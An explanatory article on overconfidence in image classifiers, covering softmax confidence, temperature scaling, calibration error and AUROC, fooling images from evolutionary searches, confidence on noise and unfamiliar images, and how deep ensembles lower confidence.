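# Overconfidence of image classifiers on noisy and out-of-distribution images, and what ensembles change

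## Logits, softmax confidence and how overconfidence is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. It also outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that people tend to read as the chance that the class is right. A classifier is overconfident when these numbers are higher than its rate of correct answers. Overconfidence matters because other systems act on the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network's confidence is low, and a diagnostic program, which should refer low-confidence cases to a doctor.

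The problem is worse for images that belong to none of the network's classes. A network trained on handwritten digits has ten outputs, one for each digit, and none for "not a digit". Given a photograph of a dog or a square of random noise, it still predicts one of the ten digits. It could do so with low confidence by spreading its probability evenly over the ten, but its confidence is often high, partly because of how the softmax turns logits into probabilities.

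### From an image to a confidence

Much of the research on this subject uses convolutional neural networks, which receive an image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. The early layers slide small filters across the grid. Each filter produces a map of where a local pattern occurs, such as an edge or a patch of texture, and later layers combine these maps into larger patterns. The final layer computes one weighted sum of the resulting features for each class. With K classes, this gives K raw scores, z₁ to z_K, called logits. A logit can be any real number, and its value is meaningful only relative to the other logits for the same image.

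The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one. For three classes with logits (2, 1, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 0.67.

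Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Multiplying every logit by a constant generally does change them.

| Logits | Relation to (2, 1, 0) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | – | 0.67 |
| (102, 101, 100) | 100 added to each | 0.67 |
| (4, 2, 0) | doubled | 0.87 |
| (10, 5, 0) | multiplied by five | 0.99 |

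The order of the classes and the relative distances between them are the same in every row, but the absolute size of the gaps changes. Confidence depends only on these gaps. It equals 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(−gap) over all the other classes), where each gap is the top class's logit minus that class's logit. Large logits therefore produce high confidence only if they also differ from one another; three logits of 100, for example, give each class a probability of one third.

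Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence to the exponential in softmax, which grows so fast that a small increase in a logit can change the output substantially. They also note that softmax is a smoothed version of a function that assigns all the probability to the largest logit, so it rarely outputs a uniform distribution, even for images unlike any in the training data.

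### Dividing the logits by a constant

Temperature scaling applies the rescaling shown in the table, dividing every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax. A temperature of 2 turns (4, 2, 0) into (2, 1, 0) and lowers the confidence from 0.87 to 0.67. As T grows, each probability approaches 1/K. As T approaches zero, the largest probability approaches 1, unless the top logits are tied. Dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the logits, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same at any temperature.

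*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a short proof that confidence falls steadily between these two limits. The proof uses β = 1/T, the number that multiplies the logits, and entropy, the usual measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. The rate at which entropy changes with β is −β times the variance of the logits, with each class weighted by its current probability. A variance cannot be negative, so scaling the logits up can never raise the entropy. Majorisation, a stronger ordering of distributions, gives the same result for most other reasonable measures of spread and for the top probability itself. Temperature scaling is also the only linear transformation of the logits that leaves the predicted class unchanged for every possible input.

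An engineer picks the temperature T after training. Using labelled images held back from training, an optimiser searches for the T at which the network assigns the true labels the highest likelihood. The search is easy because the function to minimise is convex. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out images, the best-fitting T is zero, which sets every confidence to 1. If the set was just too small to contain an error, this makes overconfidence worse. They trace the method to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter to test forecasts with two possible outcomes. Guo and colleagues made it the standard correction for neural networks.

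### False predictions and where they come from

A false prediction is any wrong class answer. *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, a 2022 workshop paper by Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues, abbreviates this to FP and a true prediction to TP. Readers may mistake FP for "false positive", which is an error made by a detector, a second step that decides which of the classifier's answers to trust. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) count a false positive when a wrong answer has enough confidence to get past the detector. If the network labels a square of noise "frog" with confidence 0.2, and the detector accepts only answers at 0.9 or above, the answer is a false prediction but not a false positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel report some of their results twice, once with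 correct answers as the positives and once with errors as the positives, so the meaning of "false positive" flips between the two.

Jaeger and colleagues sort a classifier's errors by the kind of image it got wrong. The most familiar are ordinary test errors, where the image comes from the same source as the training data and shows one of the classes the network was trained on, but the network picks a different class. This may happen because the image is unclear or because the model fits the data poorly.

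In a covariate shift, the image still belongs to one of the classifier's classes but looks different from the training images. Examples include images with blur, noise or other corruption, medical scans from another hospital's machine, satellite pictures from another season, and breeds of a known animal that the training set did not include.

In a new-class shift, the image belongs to none of the classes the classifier can choose from. Jaeger and colleagues use a classifier that separates apes from bears. For this classifier, a meerkat is a new class in a similar setting, which many papers call "near" out-of-distribution. A photograph of a house number is "far" out-of-distribution because the whole context has changed.

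Heavily damaged images are hard to place in this scheme. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues take test images that the network classified correctly and either add heavy random noise or swap their quarters diagonally. These images are corruptions by origin, but the researchers expect only false predictions on them. "Frog" would still be a defensible output for a frog in four rearranged pieces, because every part of the frog is in the picture. A wrong answer is therefore only an expectation here, not a matter of definition as it is for the meerkat. This difference affects how to interpret the simplest measure of overconfidence.

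### Average confidence and calibration error

Average confidence is the largest softmax probability for each image, averaged over a set of images. Ideally, it is high for correct predictions and low for false ones.

Most sets contain both, and there the sensible comparison is with accuracy. Guo and colleagues call a network perfectly calibrated if, of all predictions with confidence 0.8, exactly 80% are correct, and likewise at every other level. Nobody can check this directly on a finite set of images, because hardly any two have exactly the same confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual approximation. One sorts the predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence (Guo and colleagues use 15), takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence within each bin, ignores the sign, and weights each bin by its share of the images:

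ECE = Σ (images in bin m / all images) × | accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m |

Subtracting overall accuracy from overall average confidence gives a cruder figure than ECE, since excess confidence in one bin can offset a shortfall in another. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues report an example from an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separately trained networks. Its average confidence (89.43%) was less than one point above its accuracy (88.67%), but its ECE was 3.03%. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note a weakness of ECE in their survey of the field, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*: the result depends on how the bins are drawn.

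When every answer in a set is wrong, the formula reduces to the average confidence of the whole set. Accuracy is zero in every bin, so each bin contributes its average confidence times its share of the images, and these contributions add up to the overall average however the bins are chosen. An average confidence of 0.60 on photographs from unlisted classes is therefore a calibration gap of 60 points. If a few of the answers turn out to be right, as might happen with the rearranged frog, average confidence overstates the gap between confidence and accuracy.

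Neither number can reach zero on such a set, because the largest of K probabilities that sum to one must be at least their mean, 1/K. This minimum is 0.10 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred. A softmax classifier therefore always shows some miscalibration on images of unlisted classes, however good its training. The minimum also makes comparison across datasets risky, because an average confidence of 0.35 is 3.5 times the minimum for a ten-class network and 35 times the minimum for a hundred-class one.

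### Thresholds and ranking

The mean confidence of wrong answers can hide the few very confident errors that do the damage. Suppose a network gives 100 wrong answers on a ten-class problem, 95 with confidence 0.30 and 5 with confidence 0.99. The mean is only 0.33, but downstream software that acts on any answer with confidence of at least 0.9 would act on five of them. A different network that gave all 100 images a confidence of 0.60 would have a much worse mean, yet the software would act on none of its errors.

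Thresholding, the rule in this example, keeps answers whose confidence is at or above a cut-off and sends the rest to a person or a fallback system. Jaeger and colleagues describe two ways to choose the cut-off on held-out images. One is to reject no more than a given share of cases, such as 20%. The other is to reject as many as needed to bring the error rate among the remaining answers down to a target, such as 5%. Neither requires calibrated confidence, only that wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

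Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, if three correct answers have confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.3, the correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scores give 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a value under 50% means that wrong answers usually have the higher confidence.

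AUROC and average confidence can give contradictory results. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes), and examined their errors on ordinary test images.

| Dataset | Test error | Average confidence on wrong answers | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
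| MNIST | 1.69% | 86% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |

Of the three classifiers, the digit classifier has the highest average confidence on its wrong answers (86%), but also the best AUROC. This is presumably because its confidence on correct answers is so close to 1 that 86% is low by comparison. Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that softmax confidence is misleading as a probability but still quite useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

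Many papers on out-of-distribution detection use AUROC to measure how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, rather than right answers from wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues object that this rewards a method for giving high confidence to a familiar image that the classifier got wrong. They also warn against comparing AUROC across methods that alter the network, because a change in training that adds easy-to-spot errors can raise AUROC while making the classifier worse. They prefer the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds, because it counts both the errors and the failure to catch them. On that measure, none of the specialised scores they tested in 2022 beat plain softmax confidence across the whole range of failures, though some did better on images from unrelated datasets. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still call softmax confidence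 the standard baseline for out-of-distribution detection, but they rate ensembles and several newer methods clearly above it for that task.

In the same benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding can lower AUROC. When the leading logit is far enough ahead, the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1, so all images with that confidence are tied. For one vision transformer (a newer network design than the convolutional one) tested on the same CIFAR-10 images, AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers, 85.9% with the usual 32-bit numbers and 69.3% with 16-bit numbers. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit logits or dividing the logits by a temperature before softmax. Their finding is also a reason to be wary of small AUROC differences between very confident networks.

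### Why good calibration on test images does not carry over

Calibration and ranking are independent properties. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't be used to pick out errors, so its AUROC is 50%.

Calibration is also defined for a particular distribution of images and labels, so a test set measures it only for the distribution it came from. Suppose that a network gives 1,000 test images a confidence of 0.9 and gets 900 of them right. Its ECE on those images is zero. If it also gives 0.9 to 1,000 squares of noise, its ECE on the noise is 0.9, because every prediction counts as wrong.

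Temperature scaling has the same limitation. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution. Where that holds, the correction worked remarkably well on the networks of 2017. Fitting a single number, the temperature, reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. But the temperature is fitted only on familiar images and then applied to every image. A temperature of 2 rightly lowers the confidence on a test image with logits (4, 2, 0) from 0.87 to 0.67, but it lowers the confidence on a noise image with logits (10, 5, 0) only from 0.99 to 0.92, which is still above a threshold of 0.9. Some networks are also underconfident on test images. Their fitted temperature is below 1, so by the result that Mattei and Loureiro prove, the correction that improves their calibration also raises their confidence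 on noise.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate as images move away from the training distribution. Thresholds for accepting answers also become less reliable. Jaeger and colleagues set one on held-out CIFAR-100 images so that no more than 15% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The limit held almost exactly on ordinary test images but began to fail once they corrupted the images. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues argue that improving calibration on test data can conflict with better separating right from wrong answers, since a change that raises confidence across the board may help calibration but harm separation. In a 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call calibration on familiar data a weak predictor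 of behaviour under shift, and say that corrections such as temperature scaling improve calibration only on familiar data.

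## Confident answers to noise and unrelated images, 2014 to 2017

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune gave the first clear demonstration that networks can confidently classify meaningless images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They used a program to generate images that a network would classify with high confidence, and hoped that people would recognise the objects in them. The program mostly produced static and abstract patterns, which the networks still classified with near-certainty. The paper calls these "fooling images".

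The experiments used two ready-made convolutional networks. LeNet, a small network, had a test error of 0.94% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. AlexNet, a larger network, had an error of 42.6% on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How the search worked

The program was an evolutionary algorithm. For every class, it stored the image that the network had classified with the highest confidence so far. At each step, it picked a stored image at random, made a random change to it and ran the result through the network. If the altered image scored higher than the stored one for any class, it replaced the stored image for that class. The network's weights stayed fixed, and the program needed only the output probabilities.

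The program built images in two ways. The direct method stored separate numbers for each pixel and started from uniform random noise. It changed about a tenth of the numbers at a time at first, then fewer as the search went on. Its images look like television static. The indirect method evolved a small formula-like network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One change to the network can alter the whole picture, so these images have symmetry and repeated motifs.

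On the digit network, both methods reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, and none of the images looked like digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. A third method, gradient ascent, uses the network's internals to calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a chosen class, then adjusts all the pixels to raise that probability. It also produced mostly unrecognisable images with 99.99% confidence.

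Many of the patterned images contain a fragment of the object or its surroundings. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" has the blue of the sea. When the researchers erased some copies of a repeated motif, confidence often fell slightly. They took this as a sign that the networks learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall arrangement of an object.

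Nguyen and colleagues also tried to defend against fooling images by adding them to the training set as a separate class and retraining. This did not help the digit network, even after 15 rounds. For the ImageNet network, it cut the median confidence on new patterned images from 88.1% to 11.7%, perhaps because such patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from pen strokes. In an early trial of an ensemble, averaging the confidence of three networks with different designs still left a median of 65.2%.

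Their explanation is that a classifier learns where to draw the boundaries between classes. The space of possible images has a dimension for every pixel value, and the region on the "lion" side of the boundaries can be vastly larger than the part that contains photographs of lions. The classifier can therefore assign high confidence to an image that is far from any boundary but resembles nothing in the training set. A model that also estimated the probability of the image itself could lower its confidence in such cases, but in 2014 such models did not scale to ImageNet.

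### What a search cannot measure

With the original settings, the search program made about 8,000 attempts per class for static and 2,000 for patterns, then reported the best results. Its success shows that a classifier can give meaningless images high confidence, and that someone with access to its outputs can find such images. This matters for security, but it doesn't show how often a broken camera or an unexpected object would produce the same effect.

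The low figure for static on AlexNet is just as hard to interpret. The search measures confidence in a class chosen beforehand, whereas average confidence uses whichever class scores highest. A network that labeled every noise image "jellyfish" with confidence 0.95 would have an average confidence of 0.95 on noise, yet a search for any of the other 999 classes would start close to zero and might never rise much. To learn how a network treats images that nobody designed to fool it, one has to test it on such images and average its confidence.

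### Random noise and unrelated pictures

Hendrycks and Gimpel did this in 2016 with the three classifiers whose ordinary errors the previous section described. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers were 40-layer wide residual networks, a type of convolutional network. The MNIST classifier was a much simpler, fully connected network with three layers of 256 units.

The two CIFAR networks received scene photographs from the SUN dataset and images of Gaussian noise, in which each pixel value is drawn at random from a bell curve. The digit network received handwritten characters from other alphabets (Omniglot), printed letters (notMNIST), black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, Gaussian noise, and uniform noise, in which all pixel values in a range are equally likely. The AUROC in this table measures separation between images from the network's own test set and unfamiliar images, not between right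 and wrong answers.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence | AUROC, familiar against unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 56% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 77% | 88% |
| MNIST | Omniglot characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST | Printed letters | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 87% | 95% |
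| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |

The confidences are useless as probabilities. A sensible confidence on noise would be near 10% for the ten-class networks and 1% for the hundred-class one, but the averages were 77% or more. (The paper's text puts all the averages above 75%, but its table goes down to 56%.) On Gaussian noise, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks both averaged 77%, even though the CIFAR-100 network had ten times as many classes to spread its probability over. The CIFAR-100 network was also much more confident about noise than about photographs of real scenes.

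The same confidence scores separated familiar images from noise and unrelated images fairly well. Every AUROC in the table is 85% or higher, because confidence was even higher on familiar images. An engineer could use this difference to flag unfamiliar images, but only with a threshold far higher than intuition suggests. For the digit network, a threshold of 0.9 would be below its average confidence on Gaussian noise. An AUROC of 90% means that if a noise image is paired at random with a real digit, the noise image gets the higher confidence about one time in ten.

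Images that receive higher average confidence are not always harder to separate from familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was higher for noise than for scenes (77% against 72%), yet noise was easier to separate from familiar images (97% against 95%). The network probably responds similarly to all noise images, so their confidences cluster below those of most familiar images. Scene photographs vary more, and some probably receive confidence close to 1.

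In *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to ordinary images. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 1, the full range of the pixel values. A convolutional network's confidence stayed high throughout, relative to its level on clean digits. On ImageNet, confidence did not fall steadily with noise either.

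Subramanya and colleagues also changed only the brightness of one ImageNet photograph. Multiplying every pixel by 1.3 raised the confidence of VGG-16, a 16-layer network, from 0.925 to 0.969, although the brighter picture contains no new evidence about the object. Multiplying by 0.7 lowered it to 0.879. They argued that scaling up the input to such a network also scales up the logits, which widens the gaps between them. Their conclusion that larger inputs always get higher confidence is too strong, because most networks add constants at each layer that do not scale with the input. However, a later theorem established a version of it for networks with rectified linear units (ReLU) when inputs are far from the training data.

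### Overconfidence on ordinary test images is a different fault

In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that networks had become overconfident on the kinds of images they were trained to classify. This was surprising because a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, nearly matched its accuracy, with an ECE of 4.85%. The 110-layer network from the previous section made fewer mistakes, but its ECE was 16.53%. Most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

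"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (2017) traced the overconfidence of newer networks to changes in how they were built and trained, but did not claim to have proved the cause. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can only lower the loss further by pushing the probabilities closer to 1, and a larger network can push them further. In one training run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities became less reliable.

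Making networks deeper or wider raised ECE in their experiments. So did batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network during training, even though it slightly improved accuracy. Reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers had largely stopped relying on, also made calibration worse. Calibration kept improving with more weight decay well after accuracy had peaked, so someone who tunes a network for accuracy alone will tend to use too little weight decay for good calibration.

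Miscalibration on familiar images and overconfidence on noise appear to be separate faults. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 77 to 91 points for Hendrycks and Gimpel's networks on Gaussian noise, where every answer is wrong, but less than 17 points for the worst image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested on its own kind of data. Depth also matters differently, since even small, old networks can give confident answers to nonsense. The digit network that averaged 91% confidence on Gaussian noise had three layers and no convolution, and Nguyen and his co-authors fooled LeNet, the well-calibrated old design, at 99.99% confidence. Finally, a temperature fitted on held-out images repairs calibration on familiar images without any information about how the network treats noise.

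### Ordinary test images in 2025 and 2026

In *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), an 18-layer residual network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 still showed the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described in 2017. On 1,000 held-out images, its average confidence was 98.1% and its accuracy was 92.4%. Its ECE on the test set was 4.88%. Ranking answers by confidence was as useful for separating right from wrong as it had been ten years earlier, with an AUROC of 92.3% and only 8 errors among the 5,000 most confident test answers. These results come from one training run of one network, and the experiments included no noise or unfamiliar images, so they are evidence only of overconfidence on familiar images.

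*ADS-C* (2026), a paper about preventing people from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a more extreme figure, a median confidence above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 classifier on its evaluation images. At that confidence, the top logit must exceed every other by more than 11. The paper calls this overconfidence and attributes it to the quality of the model rather than the number of classes. But a good classifier's typical answer is correct, so the median alone does not show how confident the network is when it is wrong.

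Large pretrained networks have partly reversed the pattern of overconfidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs (ResNet, the Vision Transformer and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet. The newer networks were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them all to one another instead of sliding filters across it.

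They then applied 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The older networks became more overconfident as the corruption increased. In the newer ones ECE fell, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offset their initial underconfidence. Correcting that underconfidence beforehand can therefore worsen calibration on corrupted images. At the highest strength, temperature scaling left EVA's ECE 3.4 points higher than no correction. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption, which is encouraging, but all these images belonged to classes that the networks knew.

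Some pretrained models can have low confidence simply because of how their scores are scaled. CLIP and SigLIP classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, and the similarity scores serve as logits. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), the raw scores give nearly uniform probabilities. For example, if the similarities for three classes are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, softmax gives a confidence of 0.35, barely above the minimum of a third. Dividing the similarities by a temperature of 0.01 first raises the confidence to 0.99. Low confidence on a strange image is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's temperature.

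### Unfamiliar images in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on unfamiliar images mostly reports rankings or distances, so readers have to infer the average confidence. In *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and gave it handwritten letters and CIFAR-10 photographs converted to the digits' format. For each image, they measured the distance between the network's ten output probabilities and the average probabilities for correct predictions of the same class. A distance below 0.05 implies a confidence above about 0.9.

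Of the digits, 91.8% were that close, compared with 38.7% of the letters and 3.0% of the photographs. Some mistakes on letters are defensible, such as reading a "z" as a 2. The full spread of distances for the photographs implies an average confidence of about 70% at most, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel's fully connected network averaged 87% on very similar images. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the lower confidence to convolution, but they show that confidence on unrelated images depends heavily on the particular network, even for a task as old as digit recognition.

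Pretrained networks vary just as widely in how well they rank unfamiliar images. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) compares 38 trained models, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six sets of unfamiliar images. With plain softmax confidence, one large vision transformer reached an AUROC of 98.7% and a small ConvNeXt reached 95.0%. Another vision transformer, pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, reached only 56.5%, hardly better than chance. A score based on the distance to the nearest training images in that network's internal features reached 90.0%. So the network did represent the unfamiliar images differently, but its softmax output barely reflected the difference.

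In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both of the original evolutionary searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). They added a simpler search that starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over 1,000 target classes and the number of attempts per class.

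| Network | Evolved static, 8,000 | Evolved static, 50,000 | Evolved patterns, 2,000 | Black image, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 90.8% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 51.6% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The AlexNet row shows that the low median confidence for static in 2014 was mostly due to the size of the search. A larger search raised it from 26% to nearly 100%. Reaching high confidence on static took far fewer attempts with the vision transformer than with either convolutional network. The black-image search changed under 4% of the pixels on all three networks, so the resulting images are almost entirely black. Retraining with a class for fooling images gave uneven protection. On ResNet-50, it cut the median confidence for evolved static from 79.5% to 2.6%, but the black-image search, with three times as many attempts, still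 reached 99.7%.

Gupta and colleagues infer from the speed of the search that confident regions are abundant among noise images, especially for ViT-B/16. That is plausible, but the search could also be fast because small changes to the image raise confidence smoothly, which would make high-confidence images easy to reach even if they were rare.

Measuring average confidence on squares of plain noise would help to settle this, and it would be easy to do. None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 reports that average for a current network, though a figure may exist elsewhere. It would be particularly informative for networks like ConvNeXt, which are underconfident on ImageNet photographs but may respond differently to noise.

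## Averaging the probabilities of several networks, from 2016

Engineers have long combined separately trained networks into ensembles to gain accuracy, since the majority can correct one network's mistake. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using ensembles to reduce overconfidence as well. Networks that start from different random weights should learn to fit the training images, but nothing forces them to classify an unfamiliar image the same way. If their answers conflict, averaging their probabilities lowers the confidence. The method became known as deep ensembles, and Gillis and Trappenberg still called it the gold standard in 2026. Most of the dispute since 2016 has been about whether the networks do give different answers on unfamiliar images.

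The networks in a deep ensemble usually have the same design and train on the same images, differing only in their random initial weights and the order in which they process the images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own random sample of the training set, a common method for ensembles of decision trees, but this made the results worse. Such a sample repeats some images and leaves others out, so it contains only about 63% of the distinct images.

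Each network computes softmax probabilities for a new image, and the ensemble averages these for each class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five networks. On ImageNet, the error was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. They also suggested optional adversarial training, which adds copies of the training images altered slightly in the direction that most raises the loss. This helped on MNIST digits, but on photographs of house numbers it made little difference once the ensemble had several networks.

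They mainly compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less compute to train because it needs only one network. Dropout switches off random units during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training, runs the network many times on the same image and averages the softmax outputs.

### Why averaging probabilities cannot raise confidence

Write c_m for the confidence of network m, which gives no class a probability above c_m. So for any class, the mean of the M networks' probabilities is at most the mean of their confidences. This holds for every class, including the one with the highest mean probability, which is the ensemble's answer. Therefore:

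ensemble confidence ≤ (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_M) / M

The ensemble's confidence equals the mean confidence of its members when they all have the same top class, and is lower otherwise. Suppose one network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.40, while another gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.55. Their mean confidence is 0.575, but the averaged probabilities are 0.525 for "cat" and 0.475 for "dog", so the ensemble's confidence is 0.05 lower. The difference arises because the second network gave "cat" 0.10 less than "dog", and averaging over two networks halves that gap.

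If both networks predict "cat", one with confidence 0.90 and the other with 0.60, the ensemble's confidence is their mean, 0.75. The ensemble's confidence falls below the mean of its members' confidences only when the members disagree about the class.

The bound also holds for averages over a set of images, so when probabilities are averaged, the ensemble's average confidence on noise or unlisted objects cannot exceed the mean of its members' average confidences. It can still exceed that of the least confident member. Averaging logits does not guarantee this bound. On familiar images, an ensemble is usually more accurate than its members but cannot be more confident than they are on average, so well-calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble.

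### Confidence as a share of votes

When every member's confidence is close to 1, the ensemble's confidence is close to the share of members that predict its top class. The table assumes five members, each with a confidence of 0.99, and ten classes.

| How the five members split | Ensemble confidence |
|---|---|
| All agree | 0.99 |
| 4–1 | 0.79 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.59 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.40 |
| All differ | 0.20 |

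If five networks confidently agree on a wrong answer, their averaged prediction is as overconfident as their individual predictions. Lowering the confidence of the individual networks, for example with strong regularisation, reduces the overconfidence even in that case.

The number of members also limits how far averaging can lower confidence. Each member adds its own confidence, divided by the number of members, to the average probability of its chosen class, so the ensemble's confidence cannot fall much below 0.2 with five nearly certain networks, or much below 0.5 with two.

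Adding members lowers confidence only up to a point. An ensemble of six is the average of the six ensembles of five formed by leaving out one member at a time. By the same bound, its confidence cannot exceed the mean of theirs, so larger ensembles have equal or lower confidence on average. But as the ensemble grows, the leading class's share of the vote approaches the proportion of all networks trained the same way that would choose that class. If 90% of those networks would call a noise image "frog" with near-certainty, an ensemble of 5,000 will still have a confidence of about 0.9.

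### The first tests on unfamiliar images

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used three pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits and tested them on printed letters from notMNIST. They trained convolutional networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and tested them on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They also trained networks on the dog categories of ImageNet and tested them on its other categories.

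In all three cases, the ensemble became more uncertain about the unfamiliar images as the number of networks grew. Monte Carlo dropout did worse in the two comparisons that included it. On the printed letters, its entropy stayed near zero for some images, which means it put almost all the probability on one digit.

They then mixed digits and letters in one test set and accepted only answers above a chosen confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy was low even at high thresholds, because the accepted answers included confident ones to letters. The ensembles were much more robust. This is good evidence that ensembles beat dropout on these images, but the results are mostly entropy plots, which do not show average confidence directly. Entropy can also rise just because members differ in how confident they are in the same class.

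### Growing corruption

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger comparison, using ensembles of ten networks. Their image classifiers were 20-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones for ImageNet. They corrupted the test images in 16 ways at five strengths, which gave 80 altered test sets for each dataset. The table shows the ECE across these sets.

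| Dataset | Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Single network | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet | Monte Carlo dropout | 4.3% | 10.9% |
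| ImageNet | Ensemble | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Dropout was slightly better than the ensemble at the median on CIFAR-10, but the ensemble was clearly better in the harder cases. Ensembles also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. Five networks gave most of the gain, and increasing the ensemble to 50 improved results somewhat further.

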